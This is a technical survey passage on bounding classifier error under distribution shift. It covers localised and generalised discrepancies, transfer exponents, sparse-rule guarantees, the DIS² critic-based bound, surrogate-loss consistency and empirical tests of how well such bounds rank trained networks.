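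One can instead fix the hypothesis h whose error is to be bounded. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, introduced this measure, whose 0-1 version is called the *disparity discrepancy*:

disc_h(S, T) = sup over h' in H of [ E_T ℓ(h, h') − E_S ℓ(h, h') ]

The bound keeps its usual form,

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + disc_h(S, T) + λ,

because the three-step proof only needs the pair (h, h*), where h* is the best joint hypothesis. For the threshold 0.5, the disparity discrepancy between the narrow and wide environments is also 0.45. It differs from one classifier to another, so a learner who wants to minimise the bound has to choose h while an adversary searches for the worst h'. Domain-adversarial training has a similar structure.

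Their main measure, the *margin disparity discrepancy*, uses a margin loss instead of the 0-1 loss. A network usually gives each label a score and predicts the label with the highest. A margin loss charges for wrong predictions and also for correct ones that win by too little, so it changes gradually with the scores and is easier to optimise. This brings the theory closer to how people train networks with many labels, and the resulting method had the best accuracy on several difficult benchmarks in 2019. But the supremum still ranges over the whole class for h', including the pixel rule. (Fixing both classifiers gives the disagreement discrepancy, which has no supremum.)

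### Excluding hypotheses that fit the source badly

Anyone with labelled source records can discard the hypotheses that do badly on them. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a *localised discrepancy*, with a supremum over only the hypotheses whose source risk is at most r:

disc_r(S, T) = sup over h, h' in H_r of [ E_T ℓ(h, h') − E_S ℓ(h, h') ], where H_r = { h in H : R_S(h) ≤ r }

If r is greater than λ, every h in H_r satisfies

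R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + disc_r(S, T) + λ.

The source risk of h* cannot exceed λ, so h* lies in H_r and the usual proof goes through.

The localised discrepancy depends on the direction of transfer. When the narrow environment is the source, the classifiers with low source error all have thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55, and any two of them disagree ten times as often in the source as in the target. The localised discrepancy is 0 for every r below ½, so the target error is at most the source error.

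When the wide environment is the source and r = 0.01, thresholds 0.49 and 0.51 both remain in the class. They disagree on 2% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs, so the localised discrepancy is 0.18. The classifier with threshold 0.51 has 1% source error and 10% target error. The localised bound on its target error is 19%, compared with 91% from the discrepancy distance.

The difficulty is choosing r. If r is too small, H_r may exclude h*, and the bound must then use the larger joint error of the remaining hypotheses. If r is too large, the supremum includes bad hypotheses again. The learner doesn't know λ and can only estimate the source risks from a sample. With ten thousand source records and the threshold class, the sampling theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires r to exceed λ by about 0.03. At r = 0.03 the discrepancy from wide to narrow is 0.54, three times its value at r =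 0.01. However, when r and the localised discrepancy are both small, the main sampling terms shrink almost as fast as 1/m, where m is the sample size, instead of 1/√m.

Localisation removes the maximum function from the list example if r is below 2.79. The discrepancy of the remaining class may still be large, depending on what other functions the network can represent. A network that computes the minimum correctly for numbers up to 3 but fails when the input contains a 4 would remain in the class for every r.

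The pixel rule is also kept because its source error is 0, so the localised discrepancy remains 1. Another example from Zhang and colleagues shows why no amount of source data helps. Inputs are points in a unit square, hypotheses are linear classifiers, and the label depends only on the horizontal coordinate. One environment covers the whole square and the other covers only the horizontal line through its middle. When the square is the source and the line is the target, the discrepancy distance is 1 but the localised discrepancy is 0, for instance with r = 0.2. If the roles are reversed, the localised discrepancy is 1 for every r. All source points then have the same height, so two classifiers that use height in opposite ways can agree on all of them yet disagree on nearly the whole square.

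### Contracting the class with a few target labels

Even a few labelled target records can exclude hypotheses that fit the source perfectly. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, allow one member of the pair to come from a smaller set H'' instead of H. According to Zhang and colleagues, they use a small number of target labels to choose H'' so that it stays close to the best target hypothesis. Without the other refinements, the measure is

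sup over h in H and h'' in H'' of | E_S ℓ(h, h'') − E_T ℓ(h, h'') |.

This is never larger than the discrepancy distance. If the loss satisfies the triangle inequality, the three-step proof works with the best joint hypothesis in H''. The bound then has the usual form, with λ replaced by λ'', the smallest sum of source and target risk in H''. Shrinking H'' lowers the supremum but can raise λ'', which the learner can't observe exactly.

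For a particular h, the supremum only has to range over H''. In the photograph example, a single labelled test photograph excludes the pixel rule. If only the plain rule remains in H'', the supremum for that rule and λ'' are both 0, and the bound gives the rule's true error. The supremum for the pixel rule is correctly 1.

The full *generalised discrepancy* also reweights the source records. An earlier method, discrepancy minimisation, chooses a single set of weights that brings the source as close as possible to the target for all hypotheses. Cortes and colleagues let the weights depend on the hypothesis. They report better learning bounds than for discrepancy minimisation, and better results in several experiments. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy* notes that their analysis applies only to regression, where the label is a number, not binary classification.

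### The transfer exponent

All of these bounds still add a discrepancy to the source risk. If the discrepancy is 0.25, no amount of source data can bring the bound below 0.25. Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this floor by relating the two errors through a power instead of a difference. Let the *excess risk* Δ_e(h) be the risk of h in environment e minus the lowest risk that any hypothesis in H achieves there. A number ρ > 0 is a *transfer exponent* from S to T if there is a constant C such that, for every h in H,

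Δ_T(h)^ρ ≤ C · Δ_S(h).

Taking the ρ-th root gives a bound on the target:

Δ_T(h) ≤ ( C · Δ_S(h) )^(1/ρ)

If the excess source risk goes to 0, so does the excess target risk. A smaller exponent means easier transfer, and swapping S and T can change the exponent.

For example, suppose the source is uniform from 0 to 2, the target is uniform from 0 to 1, and the classifiers are thresholds, with the correct threshold at 0.5. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the target error is twice the source error. Beyond 1, the source error keeps growing but the target error stays at 0.5. The target error is therefore never more than twice the source error, so ρ = 1 with C = 2. But the labelled discrepancy is 0.25, attained for instance at the threshold 1, where the source error is 0.25 and the target error is 0.5. (Hanneke and Kpotufe write that this discrepancy is attained at the threshold 0.5, but both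 errors are 0 there.) The discrepancy distance is 0.5.

When a learner reaches 1% source error, the exponent bounds the target error at 2%. The bound from the labelled discrepancy is 26%, and the bound from the discrepancy distance is 51%. With more records, the exponent's bound falls towards 0, while the other two never fall below 25% and 50% respectively.

The exponent also determines how fast the target error falls. If the labels have no noise and the best source hypothesis is also best in the target, the excess target risk shrinks as (d/m)^(1/ρ), up to constant and logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of source records. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) describes m^(1/ρ) as the effective size of the source sample. With ρ = 2, a million source records are about as useful as a thousand target records.

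When ρ is below 1, source records are more useful than target records, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call *super-transfer*. This can happen when the source has many examples near the correct boundary. Suppose the correct threshold is 0, the target is uniform from −1 to 1, and the source density on the same interval is proportional to 1/√|x|. A classifier with 1% source error has 0.02% target error, and ρ is ½.

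Localised discrepancies do not capture this advantage, because they still compare errors by subtraction. With r = 0.01, the one-sided version is 0, so the bound on the target error is 1%. Zhang and colleagues propose a *boosted* version, which raises the source disagreement in the supremum to a power γ ≥ 1 and replaces the source risk in the bound with 2^(γ−1) · R_S(h)^γ. For γ = 2, the boosted discrepancy in this example is about 0.013% and the bound is about 0.033%, much closer to the true error.

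The exponent depends on the labels in both environments, so a learner without target labels cannot measure it. The published rates, whose constants depend on the exponent, describe how quickly learning improves but do not give a numerical guarantee. A finite exponent also requires every hypothesis that is best in the source to be best in the target. The pixel rule violates this requirement because its excess risk is 0 in the source and 1 in the target, so no finite ρ and C can satisfy the inequality. Hanneke and Kpotufe modify the definition so that the exponent can remain finite in such cases, but the bound then includes the excess target risk of the best source hypothesis.

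They also describe a check that uses unlabelled target inputs. Among the hypotheses that fit the source records nearly as well as the trained classifier, the learner finds the one that disagrees with that classifier most often on target inputs. If this disagreement is small, and some hypothesis is best in both environments, the trained classifier has a low excess target risk, up to sampling error. In the photograph example the largest disagreement is 1, so the source data alone are not enough and the learner should collect target labels. However, the search over hypotheses is as hard as before, and an incomplete search can miss a large disagreement.

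With some labelled target records, the learner can choose the hypothesis with the lowest source training error among those whose target training error is close to the lowest. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that this achieves the better of the two rates available from source data alone and from target data alone, and the learner doesn't need to know ρ. In the worst case, no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Their later paper, *Help Me Help You*, identifies two regimes that this worst-case analysis doesn't distinguish. Under weak transfer, the best rate depends on only one of the two samples, while under strong transfer the samples provide complementary information and together allow much faster learning. For example, the training photographs can narrow the class to the plain rule and the pixel rule, and the learner can then use one labelled test photograph to choose between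 them.

### Sparse rules

Aaronson and colleagues replace the assumption of a small discrepancy with one about which features matter. A hypothesis is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of the n input features. They assume that the true rule f is k-sparse and the same in both environments. They also assume that the set A of features used by f or by the learned hypothesis h has the same joint distribution in the source and the target. All other features may change in any way.

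The guarantee follows almost immediately. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A, so they disagree equally often in both environments, and

R_T(h) = R_S(h).

Here only the pair (h, f) has to behave alike in the two environments. The rest of the theorem bounds the source error. It requires (V + k log n)/ε training records, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, where V is the VC dimension of the class once the k features are fixed. Every k-sparse hypothesis that fits all of these records then has error at most ε in every target that meets the condition. Not knowing which features matter adds only the k log n term.

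The theorem gives no guarantee for the pixel rule, even if the features used by f keep their distribution. The pixel rule also uses the pixel, so A includes the pixel, whose distribution changes. If "dog" is one feature and the pixel's colour is another, a learner that considers only 1-sparse hypotheses excludes the pixel rule, which needs both features. The plain rule then fits the training photographs and transfers.

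Even for this tiny class, the discrepancy distance is 1, because "the pixel is yellow" and "always 0" agree on every training photograph and disagree on every test photograph. But "the pixel is yellow" is a poor way to tell cats from dogs, and its source error is 0.5 if both animals are equally common. Localisation with any smaller r then leaves only the plain rule, so the localised discrepancy is 0. Sparsity excludes the pixel rule and source labels exclude the rest, so the two assumptions together repair the bound in this example.

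How sparse a rule is depends on the choice of features. Recognising a dog from raw pixels, for example, takes a great many of them. Aaronson and colleagues trace the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green until some future date and blue afterwards. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue. If the features are time and the kind of stone, "emeralds are green" needs one feature and "emeralds are grue" needs two, so sparsity favours the first. But someone who described the world in terms of grue would need an extra feature to express green, and would reach the opposite conclusion. The theorem does not justify one choice of features over another.

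To depend less on this choice, they also consider rules that use only k directions in the input space, which need not line up with the original features. The same argument works if the inputs have the same distribution along the relevant directions. These rules require more records, because the VC dimension can now grow in proportion to n instead of log n.

They relax the two other assumptions as well. Suppose every event that depends only on A and has target probability at least ε has at least r times that probability in the source. (This r is unrelated to the one in the localised discrepancy.) If the labels may also be noisy or follow different rules, a k-sparse hypothesis with the lowest training error satisfies, given enough records,

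R_T(h) ≤ (R_S(h_S) + λ)/r + ε,

where h_S and λ refer to the k-sparse class, and A now contains the features of h and of the best joint hypothesis. With r = 1, this is the familiar bound without the discrepancy. The learner can check the features of h against unlabelled target inputs, but does not know which features the other hypothesis uses, and still cannot observe λ.

Aaronson and colleagues tested the idea on US census data from 2024. They trained linear models in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 input columns a model could use. The accuracies below are averages over the two classes.

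| Columns used, on average | Accuracy in California, held-out data | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Held-out accuracy in California does not predict the loss in Texas. The densest models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. However, accuracy in Texas hardly changes between 102 and 311 columns and falls sharply only beyond that. Some of that fall may come from data preparation, which set columns for categories found only in California to zero in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues compared columns one at a time and did not know which ones the true rule uses, so they present the result as an association, not a test of the theorem's condition.

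### The measures compared

The table below gives values for the narrow and wide environments, first with the narrow one as the source and then with the wide one. The last column lists what a learner cannot observe if it has no target labels, or only the few that the measure requires.

| Measure | Data needed | Supremum over | Narrow to wide; wide to narrow | Remaining unobservable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
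| Discrepancy distance | Inputs from both environments | All pairs in H | 0.9; 0.9 | λ |
| Labelled discrepancy | Labels from both environments | All h in H | 0.45; 0.45 | The measure itself |
| Source-guided discrepancy | Source labels, target inputs | All h in H, paired with h_S | 0.45; 0.45 | Best target risk; target disagreement of h_S and h_T |
| Disparity discrepancy | Inputs from both environments | All h' in H, paired with h | 0.45; 0.45 (for threshold 0.5) | λ |
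| Localised discrepancy | Source labels, target inputs | Pairs with source risk at most r | 0; 0.18 (for r = 0.01) | λ, which also limits the choice of r |
| Generalised discrepancy, without weights | Inputs from both environments, a few target labels | All h in H, paired with H'' | Depends on H'' | λ'' |
| Transfer exponent | Labels from both environments | All h in H, comparing powers of excess risk | ρ = 1, C = 1.9; ρ = 1, C = 10 | ρ and C |
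| Sparsity condition | Source labels; target inputs to check the features of h | None | Not applicable, with only one feature | Features of the true rule; λ if no sparse rule fits both environments |

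## Bounding the error of one trained classifier

Most of the bounds so far hold for every hypothesis in a class, but a hospital about to use a particular network only needs to know how often that network will be wrong. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) introduces DIS², a method that bounds the error of one trained classifier using labelled source records and unlabelled target inputs.

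### From an identity to a bound

For two fixed classifiers h and h', the *disagreement discrepancy* is their disagreement rate on the target minus that on the source:

D(h, h') = T(h ≠ h') − S(h ≠ h')

It is negative if they disagree more often on the source. Suppose that one rule f gives the correct labels in both environments. Then h errs exactly where it disagrees with f, so

R_T(h) = R_S(h) + D(h, f).

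This is an equality, with no supremum and no joint error. For the pneumonia classifier, D(h, f) is 0.128 − 0.038 = 0.09.

Since the learner doesn't know f, Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with a *critic* h', a second classifier trained to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule:

D(h, f) ≤ D(h, h')

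Substituting this into the identity gives R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D(h, h').

If the critic is the best one in a class H, D(h, h') is the disparity discrepancy of Zhang and colleagues, and the assumption holds whenever f belongs to H. Rosenfeld and Garg also want to cover rules outside H. They argue that h depends on f through training, but nobody chose f to make h fail. A critic trained to make h fail should therefore have at least as large a discrepancy with h, even if it comes from a simpler class. They add that if true rules were worst-case, classifiers would have 0% accuracy on new environments, which practically never happens.

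This plausible argument can fail badly when the true rule is complicated. In the twenty-cell example, if the source's even cells have label 0 and the target's odd cells have label 1, the classifier "always 0" has no source error but is wrong on every target input. A threshold critic disagrees with it on all inputs above some number, which are never more common in the target than in the source. The largest discrepancy for threshold critics is therefore 0, so the bound is 0 even though the true target error is 1.

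### How simple the critic should be

A critic that could compute anything would make the bound vacuous. In the photographs with the changed pixel, for example, the critic could be the pixel rule, whose discrepancy with the plain rule is 1. Rosenfeld and Garg use only linear critics, which act either on the network's features or on its *logits*, the scores it gives the possible labels. If the pixel has no influence on the logits, a critic that acts only on the logits cannot use it. The bound then stays close to the source error, which is correct if the plain rule is true but completely wrong if the pixel rule is true.

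They justify linear critics by earlier experiments in which a linear function of a network's features could often achieve high accuracy even after a large shift. Logits contain less information than features, so critics that use logits give smaller error bounds, with a greater risk that the true rule is worse than any critic.

Once training has produced h and h', the learner evaluates both on m fresh source records and n fresh target inputs. If the assumption holds for this critic, then with probability at least 1 − δ

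R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + D̂(h, h') + √( (4/m + 1/n) · ln(1/δ)/2 ),

where D̂ is the discrepancy between the samples. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A target record contributes 0 or 1 to the sum, depending on whether h and h' disagree. A source record can contribute anything from −1 to 1, because an error of h raises the sum and a disagreement with h' lowers it. This doubles the range and produces the factor of 4.

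For 10,000 records from each hospital and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.027. With the same numbers of records, sampling error contributed 0.47 to the HΔH bound for a class of VC dimension 10, even after correcting a constant. The term is smaller here because the learner now evaluates one pair of classifiers, so the bound requires no term for the richness of H.

### Training a critic to disagree

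Finding the best critic directly is intractable, as it was for the domain classifier, so the learner again minimises a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. On the source this is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, with h's predictions as the labels. On the target, Rosenfeld and Garg introduce the *disagreement logistic loss*,

ln( 1 + exp( s_y − s̄ ) ) / ln 2,

where y is the label that h predicts, s_y is the critic's score for it and s̄ is the critic's average score for all the other labels. The loss is at least 1 whenever the critic agrees with h, so its average is an upper limit on the rate of agreement. It is also convex in the scores.

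An earlier method reversed the sign of cross-entropy on the target. That loss has no lower limit, so a critic can lower it indefinitely by disagreeing with extreme confidence on a few inputs and agreeing on all the others. Rosenfeld and Garg found larger discrepancies with their loss. They also trained many critics with different starting weights and settings, and kept the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

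### The 2023 experiments

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs from later years, tumour slides from other hospitals, and drawings of objects that the network had seen only in photographs. They trained ResNet and DenseNet networks in the ordinary way, with two methods that adapt to unlabelled target images, and with two domain-adversarial methods, which make the features of the two environments hard to tell apart.

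They compared DIS² with four methods that estimate target error from the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label:

- *Average confidence* takes the mean confidence on the target as the estimated accuracy.
- *Difference of confidences* adds the drop in mean confidence from source to target to the source error.
- *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) picks the threshold below which the share of source examples equals the source error rate. The share of target examples below that threshold is the estimated target error. If 3.8% of the first hospital's patients and 9% of the second's fall below it, the estimate is 9%.
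- *Confidence optimal transport* (COT) measures how far the predicted probabilities on the target lie from the labels in the source.

All four fail if the network is confidently wrong in the new environment. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods. An estimate "holds" if the true error does not exceed it. DIS² used δ = 0.01.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Share that held | Average shortfall when it did not | Share that held, domain-adversarial |
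|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIS², features | 0.281 | 100% | none | 100% |
| DIS², logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 0.001 | 75.0% |
| DIS², logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 75.6% | 0.072 | 41.7% |
| ATC | 0.067 | 30.0% | 0.084 | 18.3% |
| COT | 0.069 | 25.6% | 0.085 | 18.3% |
| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 16.7% | 0.122 | 1.7% |
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12.2% | 0.118 | 1.7% |

The bound computed from features held in every case, but on average it was 28 percentage points above the true error. The bound computed from logits was about half as loose and held in 98.9% of cases, failing once in 90. Part of the looseness comes from small samples, since some targets had only 68 test images, for which the sampling term alone is at least 0.18.

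The confidence methods estimate the error itself rather than an upper bound on it, so it is unfair to expect their estimates to hold 99% of the time. But estimates that were too high as often as too low would hold in about half the cases, and these held much less often. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried a fairer comparison, in which they raised each method's error estimates by a constant learned on the other datasets. With a desired coverage of 95%, ATC then held in 94.4% of cases, with the same mean error as DIS² on logits. But when ATC failed, its estimate was too low by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for DIS².

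### Why domain-adversarial features break the assumption

The drop from 98.9% to 75% follows from the definition of the discrepancy. One can turn h and its critic into a domain classifier that guesses "source" where they agree and "target" where they disagree. With equal weight on the two environments, its accuracy is

½ [ S(h = h') + T(h ≠ h') ] = ½ [ 1 + D(h, h') ].

If every domain classifier of this kind is right at most 55% of the time, every critic's discrepancy is at most 0.1. Domain-adversarial training pushes the classifiers' accuracy towards 50%, so it lowers the bound whether or not it lowers the target error.

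The representation that shifted source and target onto the same interval is the extreme case. Every critic on it has a discrepancy of 0, so the bound for a classifier with no source error is 0, even though that classifier is wrong on every target input. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore do not expect the bound to always hold for such networks. The bound computed from features still held for all of them, presumably because its critics could detect differences that were no longer visible in the logits. When the bound computed from logits failed, it underestimated the error by 5.3 points on average, about half as much as ATC did.

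### When the surrogate has the wrong optimum

DIS² also requires training to find a critic with a large enough discrepancy. Suppose a classifier has 5% source error and 25% target error, so D(h, f) is 0.20. Some critic in H reaches 0.22, but training returns one with only 0.12. The bound is then 17% plus the sampling term. With large samples this total is below the true 25%, and a learner without target labels would not see that the bound is wrong.

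Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that this can happen even with perfect training. A surrogate is *Bayes consistent* if, with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, optimizing the surrogate also maximizes the true discrepancy. They show that Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate lacks this property when there are more than two labels, and so does one that Ginsberg and colleagues proposed for detecting harmful shifts.

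At a single input x, a critic that disagrees with h changes the discrepancy in proportion to the target density minus the source density, so the best critic disagrees with h wherever the target is denser. The surrogate of Rosenfeld and Garg compares the score of h's label with the average score of the other labels, and at its optimum the other labels all have the same score. With ten labels and a target 1.1 times as dense as the source, the critic that optimizes the surrogate gives h's label a probability of about 22% and each of the other nine about 9%. It therefore still predicts h's label at x, where the best critic would disagree.

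For K labels, this critic wrongly agrees with h wherever the target is between 1 and 2 − 2/K times as dense as the source. The upper limit is 1.8 for ten labels, but Marchant and colleagues leave out the division by ln 2 in the published loss, and restoring it lowers the limit to about 1.25. With the loss of Ginsberg and colleagues, the upper limit is K − 1, or 9 for ten labels. The theorem is about unrestricted critics, so it does not by itself show how much worse a linear critic on logits does.

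Marchant and colleagues propose replacing the disagreement loss with

−ln( 1 − p_y ),

where p_y is the critic's probability for h's label. Combined with cross-entropy on the source, it has its optimum where p_y equals the source density divided by the sum of the two densities. This is below ½ exactly where the target is denser. They claim that the new surrogate is consistent for any number of labels, but their proof treats a probability below ½ as disagreement, which is correct only for two labels. With three labels and a target 1.5 times as dense as the source, the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 minimise the new surrogate, and the critic still predicts h's label. For two labels, the new and old losses are equivalent and both are consistent. What the new loss does achieve with more labels is that it no longer forces the other labels to share their probability equally.

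The new loss seems to help in practice. Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than the old one in almost 80% of them. For domain-adversarial networks, the number of invalid bounds fell from 13 to 6. But with either loss, bounds failed more often than the theorem allows when δ was small.

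Larger discrepancies also make the bounds looser. The table gives some of their results for networks trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets. Each row comes from a single run, so the individual numbers are only illustrative.

| Target images | True error | Bound, original loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with added frost | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
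| CIFAR-10, pixelated | 32.0% | 47.9% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-100, changed contrast | 33.0% | 94.2% | 100% |

Here the original loss gave valid bounds, and the new one made them worse. The new loss was useful when Marchant and colleagues slightly altered some target images to make the bound too low. With half of the frosted images altered, the true error was 35.7%. The original loss gave an invalid bound of 27.0%, and the new one gave a valid bound of 51.9%. On the newly collected images, where the true error was also 35.7%, both losses gave invalid bounds, 20.2% for the original and 28.5% for the new one.

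### Looking for a milder critic

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, change the critic in the opposite direction. They argue that DIS² is too pessimistic where the two environments overlap, because the critic must agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on similar target inputs. They first train a domain classifier to estimate the probability that an input comes from the target. They then multiply each target input's disagreement loss by that probability, so target inputs that resemble source inputs count for less.

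This gives a critic that disagrees less, which makes the bound smaller. With two labels, equal sample sizes and an accurate domain classifier, the optimal critic disagrees only where the target is at least about 1.6 times as dense as the source. To reach the largest possible discrepancy, it would have to disagree wherever the target is denser. Mishra and Liu justify this critic by assuming that, within the overlap, the errors of h contribute no more to its target error than to its source error.

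The two hospitals violate this assumption. Both treat patients of all ages, so the overlap contains everyone, yet the errors add up to 3.8% at the first hospital and 12.8% at the second. With no patients outside the overlap, the theorem would give a bound of 3.8% plus the sampling term. The training method is more conservative than the theorem, because an older patient, who is six times as likely at the second hospital, still gets a weight of 0.86.

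The method reduced the mean error of the version with logits from 0.153 to 0.119 for networks without domain-adversarial training, on most of the same image datasets and one collection of online comments. The share of bounds that held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, although δ was 0.01. This is a poor trade for someone who wants a bound, though it may suit someone who wants an accurate estimate.

### Reweighting the source to estimate target error

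For tables of measurements such as patient records, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) needs no critic. It weights the source records so that chosen averages match those of the target, then uses the weighted source error to estimate the target error. Many sets of weights achieve the match, and the method picks the one closest to equal weights in Kullback–Leibler divergence to avoid estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted records.

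If the method matches the share of patients over seventy, each older patient from the first hospital gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and each younger patient gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. The weighted error is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%, which equals the error at the second hospital. Matching the averages is enough here because the classifier's error rate depends only on the age group.

More generally, suppose that for any two hypotheses in H, the indicator of the region where they disagree is a constant plus a weighted sum of the matched quantities. Then the discrepancy distance between the reweighted source and the target is 0, and the estimate is wrong by at most their joint error λ. For decision trees, this would require matching the share of patients in every possible leaf, and there are far too many leaves for that. The method instead divides each measurement and the model's output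 into ten bins and matches the share of patients in each bin. *Entropic Projection Alignment* reports estimates of target error that are 30–70% better than those of earlier methods.

The bins can miss changes in which measurements occur together. Suppose half the patients at each hospital are older and half have a fever, but 10% have both at the first hospital and 40% at the second. If the classifier errs on 30% of the patients with both and on nobody else, its error rises from 3% to 12%. Matching age and fever separately leaves every weight at 1, so the estimate stays at 3% unless the change also shifts the model's output. Like every method without target labels, this one also cannot detect reversed diagnoses.

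### Is it a guarantee?

Apart from sampling error, the assumption behind DIS² is equivalent to the bound it yields, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out. Adding R_S(h) to both sides of the assumption, D(h, f) ≤ D(h, h'), gives the bound, and subtracting it recovers the assumption. The theorem therefore gives no reason to be more confident in the bound than in the assumption.

The claim is at least specific enough to debate: if every simple rule that fits the source would give h a low target error, then a low error is more likely than a very complicated true rule. This is reasonable for photographs of familiar objects. It is harder to defend for a disease whose diagnostic criteria may differ between hospitals, because the identity itself fails if they do. Mishra and Liu give a version for that case, which uses the best joint hypothesis in place of f and adds λ to the bound. λ is also unknown without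 target labels, and they set it to 0 in their experiments.

With target labels, one can sometimes confirm the assumption afterwards. If the measured target error is far enough below the bound, the assumption was true, except with a tiny probability chosen in advance. Rosenfeld and Garg set this probability at one in a million and looked at shifts with at least 500 target examples, again without domain-adversarial training. They confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of cases for features and 25.7% for logits. The other cases are undecided, because the assumption can't be confirmed this way when the bound is close to the true error.

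They also describe a warning sign that needs no target labels. As they restricted critics to fewer combinations of features, the bounds eventually became invalid, and at about that point the critics began to learn slowly and unevenly. A score based on this behaviour was roughly related to how far the bound lay above the true error. The score can show that the critics are too simple to find much disagreement, but not that the true rule is more unusual than any critic.

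The bound is guaranteed only if the assumption is true, and δ does not include the risk that it is false. With δ = 0.01, the sampling error exceeds its allowance at most 1% of the time, but if the assumption is false by a wide margin, the bound fails however many records the learner collects. The evidence for the assumption comes mainly from image benchmarks, and for most of the networks tested, nobody had tried to make the bound fail. This is weak evidence about networks whose training lowers the discrepancy itself, or about inputs chosen to mislead the critic. The experiments found many more invalid bounds in both situations.

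## Do the bounds predict measured error?

A bound on target error may hold, lie close to the true error, or rank models and environments correctly, and doing one of these does not imply doing the others. For example, a bound of 1 always holds but cannot rank anything, while a bound that is always 0.3 above the true error is loose but ranks perfectly. The best confidence-based estimates that Rosenfeld and Garg compared with DIS² were within about 7 percentage points of the true error on average, but the true error exceeded them in most cases.

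The theorems guarantee only that a bound holds when their assumptions are met. Experiments are needed to show how close the bound is to measured error and how well ranking by the bound matches ranking by measured error.

### Twelve thousand networks

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested the theory of Ben-David and colleagues on about 12,000 trained networks. They used three collections of images. RotatedMNIST contains handwritten digits at six angles from 0 to 75 degrees, VLCS contains photographs from four sources, and PACS contains pictures in four styles, including photographs and sketches. The networks for RotatedMNIST had 386,000 parameters. Those for VLCS and PACS had 25 million and were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

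For each choice of training environments, they drew 100 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They trained a network with each combination in the ordinary way, on the pooled training images and without any target data. They used half of each target environment's images to estimate the terms of the bound and the other half to measure the error.

They computed every term on the features in the network's last layer and took H to be the class of linear classifiers on those features. For the H-divergence, they trained a domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target images and tested it on held-out images. For the HΔH-divergence, they trained two classifiers to disagree on the source and agree on the target. A single-source version pools all the training environments, while a multi-source version compares each of them with the target and averages the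 results. For λ, they used the target labels to find one classifier that does well in both environments.

### Loose bounds and separable features

The joint error λ was mostly small, so a single linear classifier on the features could usually achieve low error on both source and target. The bounds were loose because the divergence was large. Vedantam and colleagues conclude that ordinary training produces features that work in a new environment but still reveal which environment an image comes from.

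They explain this with a drawing of points in a plane. In a simple version, one feature gives the label and another gives the environment, like the pixel that was red in training and yellow at test. A linear classifier can use the second feature to separate the environments perfectly, so the bound is vacuous even though λ is 0. Ordinary training doesn't remove that feature, because it doesn't increase the source error.

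A tight bound did not always rank errors well. On RotatedMNIST, the bound with λ and the multi-source HΔH-divergence was very close to the true error, but its rank correlation with the error was only 0.42, compared with 0.57 on VLCS.

### Ranking the networks

A rank correlation compares how a measure orders the networks with how target error orders them. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. For roughly normal data, a correlation of 0.71 means that the measure puts about 76% of pairs of networks in the right order. A correlation of 0.15 gives 55%, and 0.05 gives 52%, compared with 50% by chance.

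The table combines figures from the paper and its appendix.

| Divergence | Alone | Plus source error | Plus source error and λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-divergence | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| HΔH-divergence, single-source | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| HΔH-divergence, multi-source | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Source error alone had a correlation of 0.71, so adding a divergence to it made it a much worse predictor. Without λ, no measure based on the H-divergence or the HΔH-divergence had a correlation above about 0.15, even with nonlinear domain classifiers. (The paper's main table lists 0.154 for one HΔH measure alone, but the appendix shows that this figure includes the source error.) The correlations nearest to 0 may originally have had the wrong sign, because Vedantam and colleagues reversed the sign of any measure that fell as the error rose.

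The last column looks much better, but a learner without target labels cannot compute it. Part of the improvement is also circular, because λ includes the lowest target error that a linear classifier on the same features can achieve.

The classical theory does not predict that the divergence ranks models. For a fixed class on fixed inputs, the discrepancy distance and λ are the same for every hypothesis, so the bound ranks hypotheses by source error alone. Source error was also the term in the bound that worked best here. The divergence differs between these networks only because each network computes its own features. The correlations are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that features transfer when two environments look alike on them than against the original inequality.

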